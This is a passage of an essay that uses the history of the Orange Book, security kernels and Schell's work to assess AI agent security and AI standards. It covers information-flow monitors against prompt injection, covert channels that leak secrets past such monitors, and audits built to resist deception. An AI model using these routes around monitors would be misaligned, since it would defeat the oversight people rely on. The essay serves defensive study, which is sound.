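*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that is closer to Bell–LaPadula. It labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness, and the agent's label changes with what it reads. After the agent reads an untrusted web page, a policy can bar it from sending money. An agent that reads widely would soon be unable to do much, so FIDES can also store untrusted text where the model can pass it on without reading it.

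These designs give the kind of guarantee Schell wanted, because the policy holds whatever the model produces, but they are weaker on his three properties. An agent with full use of a programmer's computer has many ways around a monitor that watches only its official tools. CaMeL's interpreter is also ordinary software, with no proofs comparable to seL4's.

Older problems also come back. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a program could reveal a secret number to whoever runs a web page by fetching the page that many times, which is a covert channel. When a useful action breaks the policy, the obvious remedy is to ask the user for permission, which gives the user the job of the officer in Rushby's Guard. But a user who sees fifty such requests a day will probably stop reading them.

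Schell's 2020 demonstration suggests another use, in machinery. He divided an industrial controller running on GEMSOS into four levels of integrity. Only the top level, which made up 0.7 per cent of the controller's code, could operate the physical device, and it kept the settings within a safe range. An AI model could run at one of the lower levels and propose any setting, and the top level would reject the dangerous ones. Engineers would need to know the safe range in advance, as they often do for a generator.

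### Aims that nobody can specify

A policy such as "no customer record may leave the company" can be written as a rule about labelled data, but "do no harm" cannot, because whether an action does harm depends on its consequences. The same paragraph of chemistry may help both a student and a poisoner. A monitor can stop a model from emailing the paragraph to a stranger, but it has no rule for deciding whether the model should show it to the user who asked. It also cannot check whether the model's advice to its user is honest.

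Dalrymple and colleagues addressed this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The proof could set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme along these lines, with Dalrymple as its director.

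Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model or measure something like the human body well enough for a proof to apply to it. The history of security kernels supports him. Bell and LaPadula modelled a computer, which people had designed and could take apart, and their model still left out the processor's timing. A model of society would leave out far more, and a capable AI system might find the omissions before its developers did. The proposal looks more promising for narrow systems with well-understood physics, such as Schell's controller.

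The shortage of skilled labour is becoming less of an obstacle to proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). With similar help from AI, a proof like the one for seL4 may no longer take 11 person-years, and developers could verify the interpreter in a system like CaMeL.

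But Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant. Nobody has defined "do no harm" that precisely. An AI model could draft a specification, but people would still have to judge whether the draft captured what they wanted. Heiser makes the same point about seL4, arguing that no proof can show that a specification meets people's expectations, because those expectations are informal. If people didn't trust the model that wrote the draft, they would have to look for deliberate omissions as well as mistakes.

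## Why did verified systems stay rare, and what does the Orange Book teach about AI standards?

Checking a security kernel takes specialists years of work, which few buyers can afford. In 1981 the US Department of Defense set up a centre at the NSA to check each product once for all buyers. Manufacturers would submit commercial products, the centre would rate them against the Orange Book, and government purchasing officers would choose from the published list. The centre expected manufacturers to move up the scale as demand grew, but most stopped near the bottom.

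### What the classes meant

The Orange Book had four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top. Schell told Yost that each division corresponded to a level of threat, although this was unspoken at the time. The last column of the table gives the number of evaluations listed for 1984 to 1998 in Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Some products appear more than once in the count because manufacturers submitted new versions.

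| Class | What it added | Threat Schell had in mind | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (for products that failed to reach a higher class) | None | – |
| C1 | Logins, and users' control over who sees their files | Amateurs, such as a bored student | 1 |
| C2 | Records of what each user did | Amateurs | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels, and rules based on them | Malicious applications, in a controlled environment | 28 |
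| B2 | Labels on everything users can reach, and a search for covert channels | As for B1 | 6 |
| B3 | A small core that meets the reference monitor requirements | As for B1 | 5 |
| A1 | A formally specified and verified design, and protected delivery | Subversion by a determined adversary | 4 |

Class B1 did not really match the threat its division was meant to address. It required hardly more assurance than C2, and Schell conceded that it gave little protection even against malicious applications. Jim Anderson called it "training wheels" because buyers could get used to labels on a B1 system and move to a stronger one later. Schell thought only Division A was good enough for the NSA, or for anyone else with information worth stealing. He and Dan Edwards, who had served on the Anderson panel, started with the requirements for resisting subversion and removed some until the lower classes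 resembled what companies already sold.

Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls an argument over whether to use a single scale, from his time as the centre's chief scientist. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed that developers instead choose from separate lists of policies, mechanisms and kinds of assurance, according to the product's purpose. Schell replied that purchasing officers knew how to specify a purchase but couldn't judge which of several competing designs was safer, so they needed a simple ranking. His colleagues agreed with him.

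The drawback was that each class bundled features with assurance. The blog post *Musings on a Book of Orange* describes these preset groupings as both a strength and a problem. Schaefer describes two virtual machine monitors, programs that make one computer behave like several, that met the A1 requirements for architecture and formal verification. Neither could track which person was doing what inside a virtual machine, so they lacked features that the book required at C1 and C2 and, under a strict reading, would have received a D.

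### Free evaluations that cost a great deal

The centre's own staff and contractors carried out the evaluations, and the government paid. Schell had wanted the government to pay in full only for A1 evaluations and perhaps share the cost of B3, leaving manufacturers to cover the rest, but officials could not work out how to bill a company such as IBM.

Manufacturers still had to pay for staff, documents and delays. The evaluators, many of them recent graduates, often had less experience than the engineers whose work they were judging. When they asked the people who wrote the Orange Book what a phrase meant, they got conflicting answers. The centre therefore began treating its rulings as case law. Schaefer says a ruling could take from weeks to years and always seemed to add requirements, which people called "criteria creep". Meanwhile the developer had to guess, knowing that a wrong guess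 about the architecture would be very expensive to correct.

As a remedy, Schell had suggested naming a real product as an example of each class. An early draft did so, but the final version left the examples out. One of them, IBM's security add-on RACF, had been a model for C2 but then received only a C1. Lipner remembers people blaming its failure to clear old data from reused storage. Schaefer, who was embarrassed to present the certificate, says the reason was that customers could switch off RACF's audit records. In both accounts, IBM was worried about performance.

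By 1990 the centre had rated only two general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above: Multics and SCOMP, a secure communications processor that Honeywell had begun under Schell's Air Force programme. By then the centre had lowered its target. Its new slogan was "C2 by '92", and a 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The centre completed two or three evaluations a year in the 1980s. In 1994 it completed 17, most of them at C2 or B1.

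Other countries had set up their own schemes, so a manufacturer that sold abroad needed a second evaluation. At the end of the 1990s, an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its European rival. It let buyers and developers write a profile of requirements for a particular kind of product, much as Claybrook had proposed.

The new scheme kept the heavy documentation, but according to Lipner, evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. This is weak evidence about A1, because so few of the evaluated products were in the top classes. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and replaced them with tests of specific features. Official evaluation was again relying on testing, which Schell considered hopeless against subversion.

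### Schell's explanation

Muehlhauser asked what had held back progress on the hard problems, and suggested that researchers might prefer easier projects or that institutions might be bad at long ones. Schell agreed that business has short horizons, but he thought that was true of every field. In his view, computer security differed from other fields in how many people stood to lose if somebody solved the problem.

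Some of them were companies that made money from insecurity. Schell advised the Black Forest Group, a consortium of very large companies, on a system of digital certificates for electronic commerce. A member from the car industry pointed out that his company's electronic transactions in a single day were worth more than all of VeriSign, which issued such certificates, so VeriSign could never cover a serious loss. The group wanted issuers to accept liability and to run their systems on something like a Class A1 platform. A large bank built a prototype with one supplier, but a bigger supplier then bought that supplier and declared its contracts void, and the group gave up. Schell could see no reason for the purchase except to stop the project, but he offered no direct evidence of that motive, and companies buy one another for many reasons.

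Schell also blamed researchers, who he said had fought against making the Orange Book a standard because customers might conclude that no more research was needed. Schaefer partly confirms this, recalling that some government agencies objected that a standard would stifle research. Schell cited MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997) for the view that research had a clear direction under the Orange Book and fragmented afterwards. But it also describes two obstacles in that direction: systems needed trusted programs, and eliminating covert channels was infeasible in practice. Lipner goes further and thinks the Orange Book led researchers into dead ends.

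As an intelligence agency, the NSA could use flaws in other people's computers, but it also had to protect computers, so it had a conflict of interest. This gave it a motive to neglect high assurance, but isn't evidence that it did so. The NSA also supported high assurance by paying for the evaluations and choosing GEMSOS for its own BLACKER network.

Schell's most specific charge is that the NSA deterred buyers by promising its own products. He told Yost that Gemini had found 30 good prospects for GEMSOS, and that all 30 decided to wait for MISSI, a multilevel system the NSA was planning. Since the NSA also certified such systems, these buyers assumed MISSI would pass, whereas Gemini could offer no guarantee. MISSI never produced a Class A1 system. David Bell reported in a retrospective that Dan Schnackenberg, who led Boeing's Class A1 work, believed MISSI had put all the A1 vendors out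 of business.

Schell's company sells GEMSOS, and Schnackenberg worked for another A1 vendor, so both had reason to blame the NSA for poor sales. Their accounts agree, and waiting would have been sensible for a cautious buyer. But we can't tell from either account how many of those prospects would have bought anything if the NSA had said nothing.

### Two bad forecasts

Schell had better evidence that manufacturers exaggerated the difficulty of the work. For example, Honeywell's engineers forecast that adding multilevel security controls to Multics would make it four times slower. They had not wanted to add the controls at all, although Ford and General Motors had both told the company that they needed something similar to protect their engineering data. Honeywell and the Pentagon's research agency split the cost equally. But the new version turned out to be slightly faster, and Honeywell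 then made it the standard release and sold the controls as an option that it could switch on.

The other case concerned the control system for Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was putting missiles on trains, and Strategic Air Command wanted to send its own missiles new targets electronically, without any risk that somebody would alter the data on the way. Schell's office wrote a request for bids that required a security kernel and a formal model of integrity. Contractors, IBM among the loudest, protested that nobody could deliver this, and the Air Force withdrew the request. Schell offered to show the critics a small kernel that already met those requirements, but they would not look at it.

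Officials then told his office to remove every mention of a security kernel. The office renamed the kernel with a single search-and-replace command and left the requirements unchanged. The contractors could not easily protest against the same thing twice. IBM won the contract and hired Ken Biba, whose integrity model the request had specified. Schell considered the system IBM built equivalent to Class A1.

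Both stories come from Schell, and they support his claim that the work was feasible. They also show that getting it done took a kind of customer most manufacturers never had. The government paid half the bill in one case and was the customer in the other, and both times Schell kept pushing until the company gave in.

### Too few customers

Lipner argues that verified systems stayed rare because hardly anyone wanted to buy them. His main example is a project he led at Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers. The company developed a security kernel for its VAX machines that could run several operating systems at once, and aimed for Class A1. It cancelled the project in 1990 because, according to Lipner, the market was too small.

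Schell instead told Muehlhauser that the cancellation showed the "draconian effect" of government restrictions on access to research results. He quoted *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991), which Paul Karger, his old partner in breaking into Multics, wrote with colleagues after working on the kernel. In the sentence Schell quotes, Karger and his colleagues call the export controls on B3 and A1 systems "extremely onerous" and write that they would probably have interfered with many foreign sales of the finished product. This supports Schell on export controls but not on access to research. It is also compatible with Lipner's explanation, since export controls make a small market smaller. The controls also gave manufacturers a reason not to seek a better rating, because it made a product harder to sell.

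Demand was weak at home too. According to Lipner, it was clear by 1990 that commercial customers did not need labels and would not use them. Even military users had trouble with them. In an experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory, a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable for handling email at several levels of classification, a task that was about to become common. Some agencies wanted to make the Orange Book optional, arguing that nobody had shown the threat was real.

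Lipner also has a stake in the argument, because he later created Microsoft's programme for building security into ordinary software development, a rival approach to Schell's. But Schell agrees with him on the central fact. Schell told Yost that manufacturers took part in the Orange Book because they expected the government to start requiring the higher classes in its contracts. He had expected this too, but it "turned out not to be right". An aerospace company later told him that its managers had no interest in high assurance because their customer wasn't insisting on Class A1.

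Weak demand is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the vested interests matter mainly because they may have caused it. The MISSI story is the most important example. If it is true, buyers existed and a government promise kept them from buying. Otherwise, few people wanted Schell's product enough to accept its price and inconvenience.

### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

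AI has no single scale like the Orange Book's. The most familiar levels are the thresholds in the safety frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In these frameworks, each company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it will add when a model has them.

A threshold measures how dangerous a model is, whereas an Orange Book class measured how well a system was protected. A model that crosses a threshold is more hazardous than its predecessors, and whether it is safe depends on the safeguards. The company usually sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds.

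Outside evaluators can correct a company's account of itself if the company gives them enough access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

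A few days after the assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Readers can't check METR's assessment because Anthropic, the company being assessed, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment still has some value, since buyers of A1 systems also relied on evaluators to check the proofs for them. But those evaluators worked for the government, which was also the main intended customer, and they applied published criteria. METR had no comparable standard to apply, and Anthropic decided what the public could see.

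Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. This is a legitimate safety concern, but a company that wanted to keep a commercial advantage would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration counted. A government evaluator with a legal right to the full evidence could at least check whether it supported METR's conclusions, without publishing it.

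### Audits and official standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits of AI companies. The lowest level is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if someone were trying to deceive the auditors. A level describes how far to trust the audit, so a company could undergo the most rigorous audit and still get a bad report.

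This is closer to Schell's thinking than the safety frameworks are, because the top level assumes there is an adversary, possibly the company itself. But the levels are a proposal, and few companies will volunteer for the highest one unless a customer, an insurer or the law requires it.

Official standards tend to cover how a company manages its AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an outside body can certify that a company has proper procedures for handling AI risks. The certificate is not evidence that any given model can withstand any given attacker. The standard is voluntary, though some customers may ask for the certificate.

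The European Union's AI Act does have legal force. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, it requires systems to be protected against attacks, including tampering with training data, a form of subversion. But it doesn't specify how capable an attacker these systems must withstand, and it lets most of their suppliers assess themselves. European standards bodies are writing the technical details, and a supplier that follows the resulting standards can presume it complies with the requirements they cover.

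The Orange Book's history suggests that people who write AI standards should set the minimum carefully. The NSA's centre thought of C2 as a first step, but once the government required it, that was what most manufacturers supplied. A law that required only the lowest level of AI audit could have the same effect. A certificate should also specify the kind of attacker the system is meant to resist. Schell knew that a C2 system could keep out only amateurs, but a buyer who saw it on a government list of evaluated products could easily have thought it was more secure.

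AI regulators will also have less time than the centre had. A developer may replace its model within months, so a ruling that takes a year could arrive after the model is no longer in use. Schell's idea of worked examples would help. If evaluators published a few complete assessments, developers could see in advance what evidence was good enough and would not have to wait for a ruling on every doubtful point. But a complete assessment would have to include the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.
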